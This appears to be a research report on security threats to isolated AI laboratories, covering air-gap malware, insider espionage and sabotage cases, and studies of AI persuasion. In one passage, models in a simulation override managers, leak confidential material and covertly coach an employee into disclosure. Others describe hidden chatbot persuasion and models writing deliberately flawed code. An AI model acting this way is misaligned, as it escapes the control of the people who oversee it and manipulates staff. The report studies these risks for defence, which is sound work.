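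These demonstrations also start after the hardest step, which is getting software onto the isolated network. In the attacks Guri's slides describe, the attacker has already done this and now wants to get data out. A blinking light does not help with that first step, and it would not be much use for stealing a large model either. If a light could leak 1,000 bits a second, one terabyte would take about 250 years to send, whereas a secret algorithm of 10,000 characters would take less than two minutes.

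### What the known cases leave out

Some attacks stay hidden for years. One of the 17 frameworks, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but researchers first described it in 2014. GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy took about five years to become public, and fast16 took about two decades. Security companies normally discover new malware through reports their products send from customers' computers. Isolated computers send none, which ESET calls a significant blind spot.

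Sabotage may be even harder to discover. The NSA noticed agent.btz because the malware tried to contact its operators. A program that only altered results, as fast16 did, would not need to send anything. The small number of known sabotage cases is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

The record also gives very little evidence of how often attackers succeed. Seventeen frameworks in 15 years could have come from 20 attempts or 2,000, and a single framework may have entered one network or dozens. Failed attempts rarely become public, because attackers keep quiet and defenders may never notice them. The cases also don't show how many networks escaped attack because they had strict rules on drives.

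AI clusters also differ from the systems in ESET's sample because they mostly run Linux, which none of the 17 frameworks attacked. The absence of Linux attacks probably reflects the desktop computers that embassies, ministries and armies use more than any special strength of Linux. In June 2026, the security company Sygnia reported that Velvet Ant, a group linked to China, had spent nearly a decade undetected on an organisation's Linux servers. The group had altered the software that checks passwords, so its activity looked like normal administration, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years*.

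Most computers in the affected part of that network had no internet access, according to SecurityBrief UK. But they were not air-gapped, because the attackers reached them over internal links from internet-facing servers. ESET's survey would not have counted this case, because the attack used no offline channel, such as a removable drive. A laboratory that cuts its training cluster off from the internet but leaves it connected to office computers would be open to the same kind of attack.

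## What have insiders done in closed programmes and AI companies?

Most of the people who carried infected drives into isolated networks did so unknowingly, but the insiders in the best-known espionage cases acted deliberately, and nearly all of them took information out without damaging the work. The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the nearest historical parallel to a race between isolated AI laboratories. Soviet spies worked at its most secret site for more than a year, and investigators caught none of them until after the war.

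### Spies at Los Alamos

The project designed its bombs at Los Alamos, a closed town in New Mexico. Guards checked passes at the gates and censors read the mail. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what their job required. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought physicists would solve problems faster if they could discuss them, so he held a regular colloquium for the scientific staff. People inside the fence therefore shared ideas fairly freely, and a well-placed person could learn a great deal.

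Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, joined British research on the atomic bomb in 1941 and offered his help to Soviet intelligence the same year. The British security service had an old report that he was a Communist, but gave it little weight because it came from Nazi officials. When he crossed the Atlantic with a group of British scientists, the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. From August 1944 he worked in the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he met a courier in Santa Fe and handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

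Klaus Fuchs's colleagues thought him quiet and dependable, and some let him look after their children. American codebreakers exposed him in 1949, about eight years after he started spying, by deciphering wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at the site from Harvard in January 1944 to work on experiments for the same bomb. While on leave in New York that October, he looked for a Soviet representative on his own initiative and volunteered what he knew, because he feared what the United States might do if it alone had nuclear weapons. The telegrams later identified him too. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the telegrams without revealing that the United States had read them. He never faced charges, and the public learned his name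 only in the 1990s.

The list of known spies kept growing long after that. In 2007 Russia honoured George Koval, an agent from Iowa trained by Soviet military intelligence, who had worked at other Manhattan Project plants. In 2019 two historians identified Oscar Seborer as another Soviet source at Los Alamos, where the machinist David Greenglass had also spied. Los Alamos therefore had at least four known spies among a few thousand staff, and the fourth was identified only after more than 70 years.

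Army counterintelligence officers also investigated about 200 suspected cases of sabotage on the project. They attributed some equipment failures to careless or disgruntled workers and confirmed no sabotage by enemy agents. The same officers missed Fuchs and Hall, so their failure to find a saboteur is weak evidence that there was none. But the spies they missed had little reason to damage anything, because the Soviet Union wanted a working design and had more to steal as the Americans progressed. A rival AI project that is behind has the same reason to leave a leading laboratory's work intact. As Thiergart argued, that incentive changes if the rival catches up.

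The Soviet bomb project was a closed laboratory that used a rival's work. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw it, suspected that the Americans might be planting false designs to waste his scientists' time. He could compare reports from spies who did not know about each other, and Soviet physicists repeated much of the work before relying on it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the project one or two years, despite these checks. An engineer who asks a rival company's chatbot to fix routine code is also using a rival's work, but is unlikely to be nearly as suspicious of it as Beria's physicists were.

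### Three later disclosures

Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira had access to secrets through routine jobs in intelligence or computing. They released them to the public or to friends, whereas Fuchs and Hall passed secrets quietly to a government.

| Insider | Access | Motive | Warning signs | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist on the British and American bomb projects | Communist conviction | A report of his Communist past | About eight years |
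| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | Fear of an American nuclear monopoly | Few that anyone acted on | Five or six years; about 50 before the public knew |
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Objection to how the United States fought its wars | Outbursts and distress that superiors had seen | A few months |
| Edward Snowden | Contractor and systems administrator at the NSA | Objection to mass surveillance | Disputed | Roughly a year |
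| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician in the Air National Guard | A wish to impress friends online | Supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence | More than a year |

Manning copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network in early 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Defense Department had banned USB drives after the agent.btz infection, but she used a rewritable disc. She confided in a hacker she had met online, and the Army learned of the leak when the hacker reported her.

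Snowden left for Hong Kong before the NSA knew it had a serious problem, and newspapers began publishing his documents in June 2013. In a 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said a civilian colleague had typed a password at Snowden's computer without knowing that Snowden could capture it or what he intended to do. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. If the memo is right, one of the largest leaks in the agency's history involved a deceived insider as well as a willing one.

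Teixeira's case shows that warning signs do little good if nobody reports them. The Air Force's inspector general found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need and had told him to stop, but had not reported him to security officials. He kept posting secrets to a chat group until the press discovered them in April 2023. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

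The Manning, Snowden and Teixeira cases ended sooner because other people learned of the leaks. Manning talked, Snowden went to reporters, and Teixeira's posts spread beyond his friends. The Los Alamos spies told only their couriers, and finding them took a codebreaking effort, aided by Soviet mistakes. An insider who altered an experiment would also have strong reason to keep quiet.

### Why Americans have spied

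The best statistics on motive come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department body that has kept a database of American spies for decades. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) analysed 209 people who committed espionage or related offences, grouping them by when they began and identifying each person's strongest motive.

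| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States, which would fit Fuchs's reasons and perhaps Hall's. "Disgruntlement" is a grievance, usually about work. "Ingratiation", Herbig's term for a wish to please somebody, has been a stronger motive than blackmail since 1980.

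The shift from money to loyalty partly reflects a change in the sample. Classic espionage, meaning passing government secrets to a foreign state, made up 95% of the cases that began in the 1980s and 78% of those since 1990. The rest of the recent group includes leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export laws. PERSEREC's previous report had already found loyalty rising and money declining, and connected this with more offenders having foreign ties. About two-thirds of the recent group had more than one motive, and Herbig warns that ranking a person's motives is subjective.

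Of the insiders who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered, friends or relatives recruited about 16%, and foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter. About 68% received no payment. Vetting that looks mainly for debt and blackmail would therefore miss many of them.

The sample contains only people whom the authorities caught or otherwise identified. Spies who were never found may have had different motives, and coercion in particular could be rare or just hard to detect. The database is also a poor guide to unwitting insiders, because someone who doesn't know that a file is harmful has usually not committed espionage. It does include people who were deceived about part of what they were doing. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, knew he was breaking the law when he gave secrets to a friend, but he believed they were going to Taiwan when they were going to China.

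An average rate can also be misleading. Sixty-seven known offenders in 26 years is fewer than three a year, and roughly four million Americans held security clearances in 2015. At that rate, a laboratory with 5,000 staff would have one known spy about every 300 years, but Los Alamos had four in under three years. The calculation is crude, since some of Herbig's offenders had no clearance and the number of clearance holders has varied, but no reasonable correction would close so large a gap. Spies were far more common at the place a rival power most wanted to reach, and a leading AI laboratory would probably resemble Los Alamos more than the average government office.

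### Thefts from technology companies

The most prominent insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. They covered the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

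Ding was not especially careful. A former defence official told The Wire China that he had gone "on a marketing spree" with the technology he allegedly stole. The original indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China. Even so, Google did not find out until late 2023, more than a year after the uploads began.

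Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts in March 2024 and later raised the number to 14. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14, seven for economic espionage and seven for trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions and had scheduled sentencing for 1 September. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

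The US government has continued to pursue the Chinese side of the case. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that it had imposed sanctions on five organisations tied to Ding. By then Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Only the finding of theft for private gain survived the August ruling, so the verdict no longer supports the claim of Chinese state espionage against AI companies, though it is often cited as proof.

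A second case is still mostly allegation. Xuechen Li was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, and had access to all parts of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal account on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and resigned three days later. The company found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, 17 days after it happened and ten days after his last day at work. xAI says Li, with his lawyer present, admitted taking the files both in person and in a handwritten statement.

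The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order against Li (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he was also under criminal investigation. OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so he never started there.

xAI also sued OpenAI for encouraging the theft, without success. In June 2026 a judge dismissed that suit for the second time and did not allow another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI ever received the material. Even if it had, the firm argues, xAI would have struggled to show that any stolen file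 had affected a finished model, because developers themselves cannot fully explain how their models work. A laboratory trying to trace a bad result to one piece of tampered code would face some of the same difficulty, though it could at least examine its own records and run the training again.

xAI had already taken many of the usual precautions. Its complaint lists background checks, security training, confidentiality agreements and a certificate that departing staff sign to confirm they have kept nothing. Li signed that certificate a week after the alleged copying. The log review found what the paperwork had missed, but only after he had gone.

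Peter Williams was much more senior, the general manager of a US defence contractor that press reports identified as Trenchant, which makes hacking tools for Western governments. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* states that over three years he stole eight components for breaking into computers and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. He spent the proceeds on holidays, jewellery, watches and houses. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

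Although Trenchant is not an AI company, its work resembles that of an isolated laboratory more than most of Google's work does. According to press accounts of the court filings, Williams took the tools off the company's secure networks on a portable drive. He also oversaw the internal inquiry into the leak, and another employee was blamed for a time. Neither rules that apply only to junior staff nor an investigation that reported to him would have stopped him.

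All three men appear to have acted for money or to advance their careers. Their employers had given them access to what they took. The public evidence does not show that a foreign intelligence service recruited any of them.

### A sabotage case at ByteDance

The only publicly known possible case of insider sabotage of AI research occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its AI models, as Fortune (2024) reported. It then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Companies in China often sue employees, but Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern for so much was unusual.

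TechNode (2024) gives ByteDance's account. The intern, a doctoral student named Tian, allegedly tampered with the code of a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. The company dismissed him in August. It said the tampering disrupted one research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other parts of the business. ByteDance also rejected claims on social media that the damage exceeded $10 million.

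No judgment in the lawsuit appears to have become public, and Tian did not respond to reporters' questions about it. The case against him therefore depends on the claims of ByteDance, the company that sued him. ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage to its main products, but also in blaming the intern for whatever damage there was. It is still reasonable to think that some interference took place, because a company gains little from inventing an embarrassing breach and suing over it.

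If ByteDance's account is right, Tian, an intern with ordinary access, disrupted model training for up to two months. He did not need a foreign sponsor or the years of preparation behind Stuxnet, because he already knew the project from inside. His alleged grievance is also common, since researchers at AI companies regularly compete for computing time. His talent as a researcher was evidently no safeguard. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reported that a paper Tian had co-written, published by ByteDance's commercial products and technology department with Peking University, won an award that December at one of the field's main conferences.

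Every other case here involves theft or disclosure. This is partly because insiders can sell secrets, publish them or take them to a new job, while a ruined experiment benefits only a rival or someone with a grudge. Theft is also easier for employers to recognise than sabotage. Google and xAI could point to copied files, but a company whose training run fails must first show that somebody made it fail, and most failed runs have innocent causes. No public case shows an outsider, whether a person or an AI model, getting an insider to sabotage AI research.

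## Can an AI model get an organisation's staff to act for it?

In 2022 a Google engineer broke his employer's rules on behalf of a chatbot, though nobody has shown that the chatbot was trying to make him do so. The engineer, Blake Lemoine, worked in Google's Responsible AI group. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased conversational model, for hate speech, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He grew concerned when its replies turned to its rights and personhood, and came to believe it was sentient.

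Lemoine first raised the matter inside Google. Fortune (2022) reported that a vice president and the head of responsible innovation rejected his evidence, and that he then went to the Washington Post. Google put him on leave in June for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July. CNN (2022) reported that the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said he had violated its employment and data security policies.

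Accounts of the breach differ. *LaMDA Comes Alive*, a short news article, says that Lemoine hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoke to a member of the US House of Representatives. But *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports him as saying that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had only made the introduction.

Lemoine's belief came from his conversations with LaMDA, and by his account so did the request for a lawyer. He decided to publish on his own, after his managers had turned him down. LaMDA's developers trained it to produce human-like speech, so its talk of rights and fears is weak evidence that it wanted anything. It also gained nothing, since Google did not accept the claim and made no publicly known change to its plans for the model. Other Google researchers also tested LaMDA, and none is known to have done the same as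 Lemoine.

The case still matters for an isolated laboratory because one employee in a large workforce was enough to cause a breach, and the model that prompted it was much weaker than those in use now. Lemoine had been at the company for about seven years, and his job was to examine the model critically. The South China Morning Post noted that he continued to believe LaMDA was sentient after experts disagreed.

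### The AI-box role-plays

People worried that an isolated AI might talk its way out long before LaMDA. In July 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *AI-Box Experiments* that developers could not keep an advanced AI safe by sealing it in hardware with a single channel to its programmers (Yudkowsky, 2002). He thought an AI more intelligent than people would persuade someone to release it, because "Humans are not secure".

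Yudkowsky tried to show that an AI could persuade a person to let it out. He played the AI, a volunteer who doubted the argument played the gatekeeper, and the two talked by text for at least two hours. Yudkowsky lists Nathan Russell as the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He offered to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they did not let him out, but both let him out. A wiki article, *AI-box experiment*, adds that he lost two of three later games.

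Only the participants know how Yudkowsky won. In a message on 9 July 2002, he explained that he was keeping the conversations secret because readers would otherwise decide that they wouldn't have been convinced. That may be true, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that would work on a person with something real to lose. The persuader was human, and the gatekeepers risked at most $20. The role-plays started a long debate, but they are very poor evidence about what an AI model could persuade an employee to do.

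### How persuasive models are in experiments

Researchers have since measured persuasion by real models, mostly on political opinions. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rate their agreement again. The effect is the difference in average agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

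The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science), covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by almost 12 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

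Tailoring arguments to the individual added surprisingly little, less than one point. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate, with nearly 30% of their claims false. The researchers also trained a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) to choose more persuasive replies, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A state that wanted a persuasive chatbot would therefore not need access to a leading company's best system.

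It was unclear for some time whether models are more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) noted that some studies had found models at least as persuasive as humans while others had found the opposite. One problem was that the humans often had little reason to try. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid human persuaders for success. Their 1,242 participants either took a quiz or tried to talk a quiz taker into a particular answer, right or wrong.

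When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers gave that answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. For wrong answers, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. These last two figures overstate how many people were misled, because each question had only two options and some people would have chosen the wrong one without persuasion. This does not affect the gap between Claude and the human persuaders. Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, but the human persuaders' did not.

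*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best comparison so far of AI and human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

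| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' lead disappeared when the researchers limited them to human typing speed and message length, so it seems to come mainly from how much information a model can supply in a few minutes. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

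Most of the effect had gone when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. In this group, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. A quick conversation can evidently change an opinion a lot, but an adversary who needed an employee to stay persuaded for a year could not count on the change lasting.

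### Persuasion that users do not ask for

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject, which someone using a chatbot at home has no obligation to do. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.

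This hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). A single open conversation on the same subject moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The estimated shift in a yes-or-no vote on the policy was 1 percentage point for the campaign and 21 for the conversation.

One reason was that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a subject that touches on jobs and money and had added features to encourage such discussions. Even users who saw the message hardly changed their minds, and the effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to keep using it.

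This is the closest any experiment has come to testing a deployed model that covertly tries to influence its users, and the results are fairly reassuring. However, Velez and colleagues gave the model restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. A more forceful campaign might have had a larger effect but would have been easier to notice.

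The shortage of opportunities to persuade people may also be specific to politics. An engineer who uses a chatbot for technical advice raises the relevant subject several times a day and wants the chatbot's opinion.

### From changing a mind to breaking a rule

An employee who takes a file out of an isolated laboratory or alters an experiment for somebody else risks losing a career and perhaps going to prison. Survey participants risk nothing by agreeing more strongly with a statement, and experiments have tested only actions slightly closer to what such an employee would have to do.

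For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults to test whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second experiment, a conversation with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. The comparison with expert humans included a similar test, in which people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI model raised the share of the bonus donated by 14.7 percentage points more than professional fundraisers did, but there was no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

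The petition study gives two reasons for caution in using the opinion experiments to predict whether people will act. First, the model versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects, though a weak one would have been hard to detect because the effect on signatures varied little between persuasion strategies. Second, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among people who had not.

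If that pattern holds at work, a model would have most success with employees who already disagree with their employer but have not acted on it. This fits what is known about human spies, most of whom in recent decades have volunteered. It also fits Lemoine, who went public only once he was convinced that Google was wrong. Making a contented employee disloyal would be much harder, and no experiment suggests that a present model can do it. Experiments are unlikely to settle the question, because researchers cannot ethically persuade people to ruin their careers.

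A person who does not know that an act is harmful has no such deterrent to overcome. Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people made fictional business decisions using more documents than they could read, helped by a model that was secretly steering them towards the wrong choice. The most aggressive version of the model led to more wrong decisions but made people suspicious. Subtler versions had no statistically significant effect. Anthropic thought that some participants had made wrong decisions through apathy or too much trust, rather than skilful manipulation by the model.

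How often a model uses manipulative language is also a poor guide to how much it influences people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% did when it had only a hidden goal. Both versions changed more minds than written information did, with no significant difference between them. Software that scans chats for manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of the influence that works.

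Akbulut and colleagues also found that the model was less effective on health supplements than on finance, and that Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones. Nobody has run this kind of test on engineers deciding whether to trust advice about their own field, where they know more than the average participant but also rely on the model more often.

### A simulated employee

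One simulation went further, involving a serious breach of an employer's rules. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 assist a safety team in a fictional version of the company. In the story, the model found evidence that the company was about to exaggerate how well a new product resisted misuse. It raised the problem with managers, who told it to drop the matter.

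After the product's launch, the model tried to contact outside reviewers, but the system blocked its message. It then turned to a junior researcher who was worried about the same thing and afraid of losing her job. Over a series of conversations, it steered her towards disclosure. She eventually asked researchers at other companies a question that drew their attention to the suspect result. The characters had instructions never to suggest going outside the company, so the idea of using her came from the model. However, the scenario did show it outside channels where only humans could post. Lynch and colleagues saw more moral conflict than calculated manipulation in its reasoning.

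Models rarely leaked the information themselves. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the model sent confidential material outside without permission.

| Models | Runs with direct disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 1 of 20 each |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 20 each |

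That makes nine disclosures in 260 runs, or about 3.5%. Each model had only 20 runs, so one that never leaked could still have a true rate as high as 16%, by the usual statistical standard. More importantly, the count left out cases where a human disclosed something with the model's help. Opus 4.5 scored zero, although it had steered the researcher. Lynch and colleagues also saw such coaching in some runs with Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they had no reliable automatic way to recognise it, so its frequency is unknown. In the most similar run with Opus 4.7, the model openly refused to use the employee in this way.

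An AI model also played the employee. A real person might have reported the assistant to her manager, asked a friend for advice or stopped replying, and it is hard to say whether people would be easier or harder to persuade than the model was. The researchers had searched for scenarios in which models would misbehave, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real work. A model may also act differently if it suspects it is being tested, even when it does not say so.

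The model in the story was also far better placed than a model outside an air gap. It could read the team's files and messages, knew everyone involved, and had built trust by helping them with earlier problems. It also had a legitimate complaint, which gave the employee a good reason to act. An outside model trying to hold back a rival would have to find or invent such a reason.

### Spies who approach staff online

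Intelligence services offer a useful comparison because they have been trying to recruit strangers online for years. In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people on LinkedIn over five years. In October 2023 MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

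The FBI has given similar warnings, including a 2020 short film inspired by Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whom a supposed recruiter had contacted on LinkedIn. Mallory sold secrets to Chinese intelligence for about $25,000 and received a 20-year prison sentence. Also in 2020, Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States. He had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy and received more than 400 CVs, mostly from Americans with security clearances. Court documents described three people who later wrote reports for him.

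The three known successes are under 1% of the 400 people, all of whom had already answered an advertisement. Some successes probably never came to light, but online recruitment clearly fails with nearly everyone. It is still worthwhile for an intelligence service because approaches are cheap and one good source can be enough.

A chatbot would have some advantages over a fake recruiter. It does not need to introduce itself, because users start the conversation and many already trust it, and it can talk to any number of people at once. But a model acting on its own aims could not easily offer the money or career that drew in people like Mallory, or meet anyone in person. Its developer may also keep records of what it said. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could find it by asking the same questions repeatedly and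 watching for changes. For now, the more likely danger is that a state uses a model to write messages for its human recruiters, who can offer money or a career and meet people in person.

### What a model outside can reach

A deployed model can reach an isolated laboratory's staff only when they are outside the air gap, for instance when they ask it something on their phones in the evening. It cannot see or help with what happens inside, so an employee it had persuaded would have to act there alone, among colleagues who might notice.

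Even so, a small chance with each employee adds up over a large staff. Suppose a laboratory's 500 employees all use the same model at home, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of getting each of them to do something harmful. The chance that it succeeds with at least one is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If the chance per person is one in 100,000, the chance of at least one success is about 0.5%.

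The calculation treats employees as independent, which is too pessimistic if the first one to become suspicious would warn the rest. Nobody has measured the chance that any one employee would comply. It is probably very low for an act the employee knows to be a betrayal, and much higher for following bad technical advice that looks ordinary.

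## What enters an isolated laboratory from outside AI models in ordinary work?

People bring most material across an air gap because they need it for work. An engineer who brings in a code library, a dataset or an idea from a chatbot means no harm and usually breaks no rule. If an outside model produced any of it, that model has affected the laboratory without persuading anyone to do anything wrong. The main such imports are code and advice, models that anyone can download, text from the web, and training data written by another company's model.

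### Code and advice

Developers already let models write much of their software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, cites a figure that AI writes 25–30% of new code at major technology companies, and the share is probably higher by now. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025.

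At least one AI developer has reportedly used a rival's model to write its code. The Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code to generate, analyse and refine its internal software, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. MiniMax also gave Claude Code instructions intended to pass it off as a MiniMax product. If that worked, the model would have been less likely to recognise that it was helping a competitor. MiniMax is not known to work behind an air gap, and there is no public sign that Claude's code harmed the company.

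Some evidence suggests that a model can write worse code for some users than for others. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when a request mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minorities. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, raises the possibility that the flaws were intentional. But political training could also have damaged the models' code by accident, and the flaws would look the same. A model that sabotaged only a rival's staff would similarly need to vary its work according to who was asking.

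A laboratory could not easily detect such a small difference by counting mistakes. Suppose a model normally makes a serious error in 2% of its code samples, but in 2.2% when it works for a particular laboratory. By the usual statistical standards, reviewers would have to check about 80,000 samples from each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

Advice leaves even less to check. If a chatbot wrongly tells an engineer that a training method won't work, the engineer may never try it, and colleagues will have no faulty file or failed experiment to examine. But researchers debate such ideas all the time, so colleagues may soon correct the mistake. No published experiment appears to have measured how often engineers at AI companies act on bad technical advice from a model.

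### Models that anyone can download

Staff working inside an air gap can use their own laboratory's models or bring in an open-weight model and run it on the isolated machines. Many American companies already run Chinese open-weight models on their own systems, though not behind air gaps.

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into companies' use of Chinese AI models. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen compared the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. A model is harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download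 it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

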